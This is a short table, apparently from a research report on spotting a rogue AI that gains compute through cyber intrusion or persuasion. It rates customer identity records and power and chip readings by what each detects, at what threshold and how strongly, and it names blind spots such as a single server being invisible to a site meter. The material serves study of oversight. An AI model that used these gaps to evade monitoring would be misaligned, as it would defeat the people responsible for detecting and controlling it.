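| Customer identity records | Cyber | A false or stolen identity, or one card behind several accounts; nothing new if the AI breaks into machines | One account, if the host verifies the customer | Moderate for tracing an attack afterwards, weak for preventing one |
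| Customer identity records | Persuasion | An accurate record of a real customer | No minimum for one recruit; at least two accounts if they share a source of payment | Weak: the documented case involved a purchase and no rented server |
| Power and chip readings | Cyber | Power use on an idle machine, or training and mining on one meant for inference | About five seconds of training on one monitored chip; one server is invisible to a site meter | Strong in small experiments on training, weak for rogue inference |
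| Power and chip readings | Persuasion | Nothing from ordinary conversations; a change of workload if the AI trains a persuasion model | About five seconds of training on one monitored chip; no minimum for conversations on a declared service | Weak: nobody has tested these methods on persuasion |
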